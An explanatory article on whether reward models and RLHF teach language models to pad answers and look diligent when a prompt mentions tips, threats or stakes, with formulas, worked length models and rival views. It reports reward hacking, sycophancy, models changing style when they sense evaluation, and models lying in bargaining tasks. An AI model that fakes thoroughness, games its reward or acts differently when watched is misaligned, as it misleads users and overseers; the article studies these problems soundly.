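# Do reward models teach language models to look thorough when stakes are mentioned?

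## Incentive prompts and training from human preferences

An incentive prompt is a request to a language model that adds a promised reward, a threat or a statement of importance without changing the task. For example, someone who wants a working program might offer the model a tip or write that a job depends on the result. The added words are called the stakes cue, and the same request without them is the neutral prompt. Incentive prompts became popular in 2023, soon after ChatGPT brought language models to a wide public. Any effect they have might come from training. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people may prefer answers that look careful. A model could therefore learn to make its answers look careful, especially when a prompt signals high stakes.

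The best-known demonstration is a small test by the programmer Theia Vogel, who posts online as thebes. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, Vogel posted a joke about tipping ChatGPT on 28 November 2023. Another user wondered whether a tip would help, and Vogel posted a result on 1 December. The request was for code for a simple neural network in PyTorch, a programming library. Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* reports that Vogel added one of three sentences to it: "I won't tip, by the way", or a promise of \$20 or of \$200 "for a perfect solution!" Each condition got five answers. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses*, which calls the test informal and unscientific, reports that answers were 11% longer than the baseline with the \$200 offer, 6% longer with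 the \$20 offer and 2% shorter with the refusal.

Vogel measured the length of the answers but not whether the longer code ran any better, although Windows Central promised "accurate" responses in its headline. Vogel attributed the extra length to added detail, and noticed that ChatGPT mentioned the tip only when asked about it, and then declined the money. With only five answers per condition, a 2% gap could easily be chance. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B wrote slightly shorter answers when the prompt included a promise of money (440 tokens, or word fragments, against 452) and longer ones when it included a threat of losing money (470).

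Vogel told Mauran that a model trained only on internet text might well connect tips with longer answers, because the two probably go together on some forums. Vogel had expected ChatGPT's training on human preferences to erase this connection and was surprised that it survived. That expectation is nearly the reverse of the explanation above, in which the same training creates the connection.

### Kinds of incentive prompt

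Vogel's prompt offers a tip, which rewards a good answer, whereas a penalty punishes a bad one. *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) recommends both in its list of 26 prompting principles. One principle suggests adding "I'm going to tip \$xxx for a better solution!" and another suggests the phrase "You will be penalized". Threats go further and name a harm, as when a developer tells a chatbot that it will die if it breaks a rule.

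Appeals to personal importance put the user's interests at stake instead of the model's. The standard example, "This is very important to my career", comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). Li, Wang and colleagues wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories and put them at the end of ordinary prompts. Not all eleven contain a stakes cue. Some offer encouragement ("believe in your abilities"), and some prompt the model to take another look, which comes close to changing the task.

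*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a 2026 evaluation of leading models, reports that companies often put lines such as "you are graded on accuracy" into a system's standing instructions, and that such lines had no effect in the four tasks where it tested them. Researchers have also run controlled tests of tips. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested Vogel's idea on classification tasks, where longer answers don't score higher. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, found 68.6% accuracy across 23 models with a promised bonus and 68.5% with a neutral prompt.

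### Training towards preferred answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". After only this first stage of training, a large model names George W. Bush, then continues with irrelevant web-like text about senators, gambling law and other topics. A model with further training gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

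Part of that further training is preference training, which moves a model towards answers that graders prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a model that can already follow instructions and then proceed in three steps:

1. They collect comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one.
2. They fit a reward model to those choices. This is usually a language model with a small addition that turns its reading of a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score.
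3. They train the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

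Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt. The exponential, exp, makes every score positive, so each answer has a positive share of the total. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) gives the same probability directly from A's lead over B, which is the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, raters are expected to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%.

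Developers fit the reward model by maximising the probability it assigns to the raters' choices. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the comparisons. This loss contains no information about the raters' reasons. One rater may choose the longer answer because it supplies a missing fact and another because it looks thorough, but both choices look the same in the data. Any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer can help the reward model predict choices.

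This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of its predictions. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can therefore show that one kind of answer beats another by a wider or narrower margin when the prompt sounds important than for other prompts, but not whether important-sounding prompts deserve higher scores overall.

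In the third step the policy has two things to balance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy π assigns a probability to each possible answer y to each prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of the starting model, and it is zero when the two agree. β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. Without such a penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

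This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives together with the objective:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best possible policy, π⋆, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. In this ideal form, then, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already have written.

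The reweighting can be severe. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a padded answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the padded answer one point higher. The share of padded answers rises to 23% when β is 1 and to 86% when β is 0.25. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model may grow in the policy.

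Real training only approximates this solution, and Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several components of training after the first stage. A newer component, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. An unsupported claim of having checked the work earns no reward under this method. Automated graders have also replaced people in much of the comparing, and in many popular datasets a strong language model decides which answer is better.

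### Reward hacking

Developers want good answers, but they train against a score that only estimates how good an answer is. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward without improving what the developers wanted it to measure. The model doesn't have to intend this. If a stylistic habit raises the score, the algorithm makes that habit more common, whether or not it helps readers.

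*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives concrete examples from a model that writes supportive replies with clinical content. The paper lists penalties for bad habits, with the step at which each penalty was created. The penalty from step 117 is for restating the person's last message in denser, more clinical language, which adds length but no content. Another, from step 152, is for using dashes and asides in nearly every clause, which, according to its description, "mimics depth without adding clinical substance". A third, from step 162, is for explaining why a technique works when the person hasn't asked. A hurried reader would see most of these habits as signs of effort.

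### Visible diligence and correctness

Visible diligence means the features of an answer that readers take as signs of care: length, lists and headings, caveats, shown steps, and claims of having checked. Correctness means that the answer meets a standard that ignores style, such as matching a known solution exactly or, for a program, passing its tests.

An invented example shows how an answer can look thorough and still be wrong. Suppose the question is what an £80 item costs after a shop raises its price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%. One answer is just "£80." The other opens with a promise to work through the problem carefully, then gives three numbered steps: a rise of 25% and a cut of 20% make a net rise of 5%; 5% of £80 is £4; the final price is £84. It ends with a claim that the calculation has been double-checked and a note that sales tax may apply. The short answer is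 right, since the price goes up to £100 and back down to £80. The long one is wrong at its first step, because the cut applies to the higher price. A rater who does the sum will choose the short answer, but one with forty more comparisons to get through might choose the long one.

An answer that looks diligent can also have substance. Models often work out their answers in the steps they write, and a caveat may be what the reader needed. Lambert contrasts two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings, numbered steps for tonight, daily habits and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists. The second looks far more diligent, and it also contains more advice.

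Essays have no answer key, so researchers rely on judges, which makes it hard to separate quality from the appearance of quality. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) added a passage to prompts stressing the importance of a competition and the need to perform well. Across essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, responses to prompts with the passage won 76.8% of the judged comparisons. The win rate doesn't show whether the writing was better or only looked better to the judges.

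### Four separate questions

To find out whether the incentive prompt improves answers, researchers must test it and the neutral prompt on the same tasks and compare how often the answers are correct.

Vogel's test addresses only one of the four questions, whether the response's appearance changes. Counting words, headings or caveats is enough to answer it.

To test whether graders reward the appearance of thoroughness, researchers can give people or reward models pairs of answers that have the same substance but differ in how thorough they look, and record which ones they choose. This test doesn't require an incentive prompt.

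Did training tie the appearance to stakes? A general taste for thorough-looking answers would not do it, since that taste would make answers to every prompt look more thorough. The explanation needs a stakes-dependent preference, meaning a preference for visible diligence that is stronger when the prompt contains a stakes cue. The formula for the best policy makes this exact. Divide the probability of a diligent-looking answer by that of a plain one, and Z(x) drops out:

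π⋆(diligent | x) / π⋆(plain | x) = [π₀(diligent | x) / π₀(plain | x)] · exp([r(x, diligent) − r(x, plain)]/β)

A stakes cue in the prompt x can raise this ratio in two ways. The starting model may already favour diligent-looking answers after such a cue, as Vogel suspected of tips, or the cue may widen the gap in reward between the two answers. If the gap is the same with and without the cue, training multiplies the ratio by the same number in both cases and preserves the starting model's association between tips and length. Longer answers after a tip, even from a model trained with RLHF, are therefore weak evidence that RLHF created the link. Vogel's opposite expectation, that RLHF would erase the link, also requires the gap to change with the cue, because graders would have to favour visible diligence less when a prompt mentions a tip.

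## The view that preference training teaches models to perform thoroughness

The view that training tied visible diligence to stakes rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Graders can't check everything in an answer, so they judge it partly by signs of care.
2. Reward models learn from the graders' choices and give those signs a higher score.
3. Training against the reward model makes the signs more common in the policy's answers.
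4. Signs of care paid most on training prompts that contained stakes cues, so the policy learned to produce more of them after such cues.

Only the last claim is about stakes; the first three apply to every prompt.

### From graders' choices to the policy's habits

A grader may not have time to check a long answer properly, and some answers require knowledge the grader lacks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats people's difficulty in judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, and adds that models can exploit the difference between good answers and highly rated ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) raises the same concern about models whose abilities exceed what people can evaluate.

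Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind report, that raters who find the content hard to evaluate, or who are tired or careless, may fall back on a "longer is better" rule. Human ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) are consistent with this. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer, so looking cautious doesn't always raise ratings. These are correlations, and the longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted.

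Shah and colleagues add that a reward model could learn to favour length even from raters who only want informative answers. More data may not correct this mistake. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same choices, however many choices there are, so it can be impossible to tell a worthless feature from a valuable one.

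The claim about amplification has the firmest support, because it follows from the formula for the best policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the formula implies for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their result covers any behaviour that one can measure in an answer. When the penalty β is strong, so that training moves the policy only a little, the average amount of the behaviour changes by approximately

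change ≈ Cov(behaviour, reward) / β

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the behaviour and the reward vary together across the starting model's answers to the prompt. If answers with headings tend to score higher than answers without them, training produces more headings. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify such a bias when it is already present in the reward, but doesn't create it.

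### Why stakes cues might matter

A caveat in an answer about drug doses looks responsible to a rater because a missed warning could hurt someone, while the same caveat in an answer about film titles looks like padding. High-stakes questions also tend to come from fields like medicine and law, where an untrained rater can check less of the content and may rely more on how the answer looks. If people who ask such questions often mention what they stand to lose, then mentions of stakes would have tended to appear in the prompts where signs of care raised the score most.

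On this view, raters may be right to favor warnings when the stakes are high, since a warning is more useful when an error would do more harm. The problem arises if the policy learns to make its answers look careful without doing the work that careful answers usually involve.

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) come close to making this claim in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that its style changed when prompts resembled an exam. They conjecture that instruction tuning and RLHF taught the model a hidden variable akin to "evaluation context", an internal signal that someone is assessing the answer. Marking schemes, warnings that someone will review the reasoning, and standard phrases of praise probably appeared in training alongside longer explanations, a cautious tone and strict formatting. On this account, the model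 adopts that style whenever the prompt suggests an assessment, even if it does the task no better.

Ahmed and colleagues offer this mechanism as plausible but do not test it. Their experiments vary the prompts to one finished model, so they can't show which stage of training produced the pattern, and they don't claim to have identified anything inside the model. Assessment also differs from stakes. "This is very important to my career" suggests that the answer matters, but not that an examiner will read it. The conjecture extends to incentive prompts only if the model treats assessment and stakes alike or if training gave it a similar variable for importance. The direction of the effect might differ too. Ahmed and colleagues think that incentive wording shifts a model between holding back and answering decisively. If so, a promised reward for confidence could make answers shorter and less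 cautious.

Sycophancy is a useful precedent because it shows that the reward for a feature can depend on what the user wrote. The same sentence can agree with one user and contradict another, so Shapira and colleagues describe the bias as a preference that depends on the prompt rather than a leaning towards one side of a debate. They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

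Reward models may detect stakes less easily than agreement with the user. Agreement is a direct relation between the prompt and the answer, while a sentence about someone's career has no such relation to a heading or a worked step. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports tests on reasoning problems which suggest that reward models rely heavily on complete reasoning steps and learned patterns, and it questions whether they understand the problems at all. If a reward model's scores depend little on the question, it could favour answers that show their steps on every prompt, but adding a sentence about stakes would be unlikely to strengthen that preference.

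### A simple model of answer length

How strong would a stakes-dependent preference have to be? Length is the easiest sign of care to work with, because it is a number. Let d be the length of an answer in words. Suppose that the starting model's answers to a given prompt have lengths that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose also that the reward model adds k points for every word, and that the rest of its score has nothing to do with length. The formula for the best policy then gives the probability of each length after training:

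π⋆(d) ∝ exp(−(d − m)² / 2s²) · exp(kd/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the original bell curve, and the second is the extra weight that training gives to longer answers. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, and some algebra turns the sum into a single square:

−(d − m)² / 2s² + kd/β = −(d − [m + s²k/β])² / 2s² + constant

The constant is the same for every length, so it drops out when the probabilities have to add up to one. The result is another bell curve with the same standard deviation and a higher mean:

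new mean = m + s²k/β

Lamparth and colleagues give the general version of this result, which covers several features at once.

The spread s matters because training only reweights the starting model's answers. If a model always wrote 200 words, its spread would be zero, and no reward for length could make its answers longer. If the spread is wide, the model already produces many long answers, and training can make them more common.

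A slight preference for longer answers can have a large effect. If β = 0.1 and k = 0.002, an answer 100 words longer than its rival scores 0.2 points more, and the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would choose it 55% of the time. But k/β is 0.02, so if s is 50, training adds 2,500 × 0.02 = 50 words to the average answer.

Before preference training, the model writes an average of 200 words after the neutral prompt and 210 after the incentive prompt, perhaps because the two kinds of request drew different replies in the internet text it learned from. For the neutral prompt, s is 50 and k/β is 0.02 throughout, so preference training raises the mean length to 250 words. The table shows three possibilities for the incentive prompt.

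| Situation | s, incentive prompt | k/β, incentive prompt | Neutral mean after training | Incentive mean after training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for length with and without the cue | 50 | 0.02 | 250 | 260 | 10 |
| Larger reward for length after the cue | 50 | 0.03 | 250 | 285 | 35 |
| Same reward, wider spread after the cue | 60 | 0.02 | 250 | 282 | 32 |

If the reward for length and the spread of answer lengths are the same for both prompts, both mean lengths rise by 50 words and the gap stays at 10. A uniform length bias therefore lengthens every answer without creating a new stakes effect. As a percentage, the gap shrinks from 5% to 4% because the answers are longer.

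If the reward for length is 50% larger after a stakes cue, the incentive mean becomes 210 + 2,500 × 0.03 = 285 words and the gap grows to 35 words. The view depends on this kind of stakes-dependent preference, which could be very hard to see in raters' choices. With β still at 0.1, raters would choose the answer with 100 extra words 57% of the time after the cue and 55% of the time without it. A researcher would need about 6,400 comparisons for each kind of prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A reward model is easier to test because it gives scores directly instead of a noisy choice between two answers.

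The gap can also grow without any such preference. If the reward per word is the same for both prompts, but the starting model's answers vary more after the cue, with a standard deviation of 60 words instead of 50, the mean length after the cue becomes 210 + 3,600 × 0.02 = 282 words, and the gap is 32 words. Measuring only the finished model would show answers about 13% longer after the cue, compared with 14% under the stakes-dependent preference. Vogel's small test of tips couldn't distinguish these two cases.

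The three cases are instances of one equation, in which the subscript 1 stands for the incentive prompt and 0 for the neutral prompt:

gap after training = (m₁ − m₀) + (s₁²k₁ − s₀²k₀) / β

The difference m₁ − m₀ is the gap that the starting model already had. Training adds the rest, which depends on both the reward and the spread. Weakening the penalty β makes this added part larger whether it comes from the reward or the spread, so we can't identify the cause of a gap just from seeing it grow with stronger training.

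The spreads in this example, 25% and 29% of the mean, are realistic. *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) had 13 models answer each of several thousand prompts ten times. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, the standard deviation of length for a single prompt averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean. Spread varies from one set of prompts to another, but *CASTILLO* didn't add stakes cues to its prompts, so it doesn't show whether a cue would widen the spread.

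### Features that an answer has or lacks

Training affects caveats and claims of checking differently from length, because an answer either contains one or doesn't. Suppose the starting model adds a caveat to 10% of its answers after a neutral prompt and 20% after an incentive prompt, and that a caveat raises the score by β in both cases. Training then multiplies the odds of a caveat by about 2.72 for both prompts, so the shares rise to 23% and 40%. The gap grows from 10 to 17 percentage points, although the reward model treats the two prompts alike.

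The reason is again the spread among answers. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the share depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share before training. This product is 0.09 when p is 10% and 0.16 when p is 20%. It is close to zero when nearly all answers have a feature or nearly all lack it, so training then changes the share little. The ratio of the odds avoids this problem. In this example it is 2.25 both before and after training, and it would change only if the reward for a caveat depended on the cue. A study that reports only percentage points could therefore conclude that the reward for caveats depends on the stakes when it is actually uniform.

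### What the calculation leaves out

Real answer lengths don't follow the bell curve that the calculation assumes. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The average skewness was 3.10, compared with zero for a bell curve, meaning that a few answers were far longer than the rest. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found heavy-tailed lengths for repeated answers to the same prompt.

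The expression s²k/β still holds approximately for other distributions when training is gentle, because it equals the covariance of length and reward divided by β. With stronger training, long tails matter much more. If lengths for the neutral prompt follow a shifted gamma distribution with a skewness of 1, and the mean, spread and reward stay the same, training adds 100 words instead of 50. At a skewness of 2 the formula has no solution, because the extra weight for long answers grows as quickly as long answers become rare. In practice, a cap on length would stop the growth, as would a reward model that gave nothing for words beyond some point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that the KL penalty does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails. A stakes cue might therefore widen the gap just by making very long answers a little more common in the starting model.

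The calculation also assumes that quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers to a prompt tend to be better, and the reward model gives them higher scores for that reason, training lengthens the answers even when k is zero. Answers to serious questions may well gain more from extra detail than answers to casual ones, in which case a larger reward for length after a stakes cue would be partly justified.

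Treating length on its own is also a simplification. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues give for several features, an unrewarded feature can still become more common because it tends to accompany a rewarded one. If long answers usually have headings, rewarding length also makes headings more common. An increase in headings after training is therefore weak evidence that graders like headings.

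*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the formula's reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The formula treats each prompt separately, whereas real training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts. Suppose stakes cues mostly appeared in hard questions, and graders rewarded signs of care because the questions were hard. Because the weights are shared, the policy might then learn to react to the cue itself and carry the habit over to easy questions, even if the reward model gave the cue no weight. This variant of the view is harder to refute, because a test of the reward model alone could miss the effect.

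### Predictions

If all four claims are true, the following should hold:

1. Models with preference training show more visible diligence after an incentive prompt than after the neutral prompt. The view fails without this result, but the result alone is weak support for it.
2. Appearance changes more than correctness. Where the extra steps or checks do no real work, correctness doesn't change at all. The prediction is less clear for problems that a model solves by writing out its steps, because a habit of showing more steps could raise correctness by accident.
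3. Graders prefer the more diligent-looking of two answers with the same substance, and they do so more strongly when the content is hard to check.
4. Adding a stakes cue to the prompt, with both answers unchanged, raises the reward model's score for the diligent-looking answer relative to the plain one. This is the most direct test of a stakes-dependent preference. *Poolwise* (2026) uses a suitable method: it scores the same responses under their own prompts, under other prompts and under three rewordings of the original. The rewordings matter because scores can shift with any change of wording, so the cue has to do more than a harmless paraphrase does.
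5. Preference training widens the gap between the two kinds of prompt by more than the starting model's spread can explain. To check this, researchers need many answers from the same model before and after training. For length, they can estimate m and s for each prompt from the earlier answers, calculate the gap that a uniform reward would produce, and compare it with the gap they find.
6. Making the reward for visible diligence the same with and without the cue removes the extra widening. A model whose only further training rewards correct final answers, without regard to style, doesn't develop it in the first place.

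Testing the last prediction requires a training experiment that measures more than length. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A developer who removed only the reward for length might therefore find that incentive prompts no longer produced longer answers, but miss that they now produced more confident ones.

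## The rival views: better work, no effect, or another source

The view that preference training taught models to look thorough has several rivals. Some researchers think that mentioning stakes makes models do better work, and others think it has no effect. Models may also look more thorough for another reason, either because they learned to from human writing or because they interpret the request sensibly.

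### Better work

Encouragement and social pressure can affect how well people perform, and Li and colleagues, who introduced the career sentence, proposed that similar wording might help models. They drew on three theories. Self-monitoring is the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to a social situation and to other people's reactions. Social cognitive theory includes the idea that people who believe in their own ability set harder goals, put in more effort and persist for longer. Research on emotion regulation describes techniques such as reappraisal, in which people stay motivated by learning to see a challenge more positively. Li and colleagues take the gains they measured as evidence that emotional wording improves models' performance too.

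Not all of the theories give reason to expect better work, however. Li and colleagues place "This is very important to my career" under self-monitoring, which they connect with self-presentation and impression management. They wanted the sentence to encourage the model to help its user make a better impression, which could favour polish as easily as accuracy. They also acknowledge, but don't explain, a conflict with psychology, where studies suggest that emotion can influence people's behaviour and attitudes but that emotional stimuli don't simply improve their reasoning.

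To see how its eleven emotional sentences work, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) estimated how much each word of a prompt contributed to the output of Flan-T5-Large, a small open model, as it judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The estimate used gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to a small change in the model's representation of a word. Positive words such as "confidence" and "success" contributed heavily. But a word that misled the model could have just as large a gradient, so this is evidence that the words affected the output, not that they improved it. Two of the eleven sentences also ask for a confidence score, and one of those also asks for reasons, so any gain from them might come from the changed task. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) concluded that fixed emotional prefixes are not a reliable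 way to raise accuracy.

The best current argument for real improvement relies on computation instead of emotion. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Each token requires another pass through the network, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. Ignoring the cost of looking back over earlier text, a common rule of thumb is:

arithmetic operations ≈ 2 × number of weights in use × number of tokens

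If a stakes cue leads to longer reasoning, the model does more computation, some of which might catch a mistake. For example, a model that uses 8 billion weights would need about 3.2 trillion operations to write 200 tokens and 32 trillion to write 2,000.

In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. The extra tokens can also affect accuracy. In an experiment described in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), preventing reasoning models from producing certain words that prompt further thought significantly lowered their scores on mathematics problems, while blocking other words had little or no effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* raises the hypothesis that some apparent limits of models come from too little effort rather than a lack of ability.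 *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling reasoning models to think hard if the task is well defined.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help, though. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort setting to 0.693 at the highest. A small open model did best when its thinking was limited to 1,500 tokens, rather than unlimited or turned off. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first words of a model's answers and let it write the rest. Some openings led to answers twice as long as those from the most effective opening, but these longer answers scored lower than answers with no fixed opening.

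The case for better work also depends on what counts as effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, an automated judge rated effort from the finished answer, so the ratings are closer to a measure of visible diligence than of work. Where motivating prompts helped, they raised the effort ratings more than overall performance. That result fits the view that models make their answers look thorough at least as well as it fits the view that they work harder.

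### No effect

Economists have a standard account of why a bonus makes people try harder. Suppose that a person chooses a level of effort e to maximise

b · p(e) − c(e)

where b is the bonus, p(e) is the chance of a correct answer and c(e) is the cost of the effort in time and fatigue. The best choice satisfies b · p′(e) = c′(e), which means that the person stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. A larger bonus moves that point further out.

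Belotti and colleagues argue that this account can't apply to language models, because they have "no effort margin to adjust". Each query sets off a fixed computational process that depends on the model's architecture, and a sentence about money doesn't alter it. In their view, models are always at maximum effort, which would explain why a promised bonus of \$0.50 per correct answer didn't affect accuracy.

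The argument leaves out how many tokens the model writes. The architecture largely fixes the computation per token, but the prompt can change the number of tokens and therefore the total computation per answer. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that urgent wording reduced token use in nearly all the models it tested. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, a threatened loss of money consistently increased token use. Ahmed and colleagues found that exam-like prompts lengthened GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning by hundreds of characters and sometimes by more than a thousand. But their prompts also asked the model to show its work, so the urgency and money results are better evidence of how wording affects length when the task stays the same.

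In their own experiment, Belotti and colleagues set effort to "high" for models with a variable reasoning budget and let reasoning take up to 80% of a 2,048-token limit, or about 1,638 tokens. They marked any answer that exceeded the limit as wrong, so a model that reasoned for longer risked losing the point. A promised bonus could do little to raise effort under these conditions. They recorded token use but compared the bonus and no-bonus prompts only on accuracy, so their results don't show whether the promise changed the amount of reasoning.

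Effort settings have mixed effects. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they substantially changed the length of reasoning in five of six adjustable models, but in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the setting made almost no difference on arithmetic and only a modest one elsewhere. The latter paper interprets the setting as an upper limit on tokens, and training as largely determining how a model uses them. If so, models can vary their effort, but a stakes cue will change it only if training has linked such cues to longer reasoning. This suggests a more defensible version of the no-effect view, in which a model could work harder after a promise but has never learned to.

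### Binding and verbal incentives

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* supports a view of this kind by distinguishing binding incentives, which change the payoff inside the task, from verbal ones, which are only statements that the result matters.

Its clearest case of binding stakes is a bargaining game in which two agents divide 100 units in proportion to the values they state. If an agent's true value is 1 and its honest partner's is 100, the agent gets about 1 unit by telling the truth and 50 by also claiming 100. The experimenters set the penalty for a misstatement at 0, 80 or 250, and the largest penalty made lying a losing choice under the rules. At that level the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the group without reasoning, hardly changed. A sales task instead used verbal incentives, with prompts that said performance was not tracked,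 offered 10 points per sale, or offered 100 points and called them the primary measure of performance.

For each task, the paper reports a slope, the average change in manipulation per step up in the incentive across six models, ignoring direction. The slopes were 0.250 for bargaining and 0.181 for a committee task, both of which it classifies as binding. The four tasks with verbal incentives had slopes between 0.010 and 0.079. The paper concludes that verbal incentives have no effect unless the structure of the task backs them up.

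This division isn't clean, because the committee incentive also consists only of words. The agent is told that it "earns points" if its favoured candidate does well, and the paper classifies this incentive as verbal in its own list of prompts. Moving it to that group leaves bargaining as the only binding task and raises the largest verbal slope to 0.181. Averages also hide large differences between models. In an email-sorting task with an average slope of 0.079, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slope of 0.203 and Grok 4 one of 0.187, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had slopes close to zero. The paper also warns that the sizes of slopes aren't directly comparable across tasks, but its conclusion about incentives depends on such a comparison. All of these slopes measure manipulation, which may respond to incentives differently from correctness or style.

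The bargaining penalty is also just text in a prompt, and the model loses nothing outside the game. The penalty works because it changes which move is best, so a model that reasons about the rules has to take it into account. Incentive prompts, such as tips, threats and appeals to someone's career, by definition leave the task unchanged, so the bargaining result gives no reason to expect that a bigger tip would work better.

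*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests verbal promises more directly. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from illness, and these choices were used to rank the outcomes for each model. The models then wrote texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if their text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But texts written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated outcome. Words about consequences can therefore affect a model's writing, even if attractive promises don't improve it.

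### Imitation and implied requests

The change in style could also predate preference training. Vogel suspected this of tips, and human writing could link important requests with fuller replies in the same way. Wang and colleagues show that training text can create such a link without preference training. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in data from a late stage of a model's initial training, where "Okay" opened most of the machine-written examples of reasoning. When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step". However, the experiment didn't involve stakes cues and its examples of reasoning were synthetic, so it shows that imitation could produce the effect,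 but not that ordinary human writing did.

A model might also read "this is important" as a polite request for more detail, as a colleague would. The writing experiments in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fit this reading well. In the test of the passage about performing well, both prompts promised the same funding for a children's hospital, so the promise can't explain why the passage improved the judges' verdicts. Calling the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one also helped, winning 61.2% of comparisons, although that change added no stakes. Both changes indicate the standard of work the user wants.

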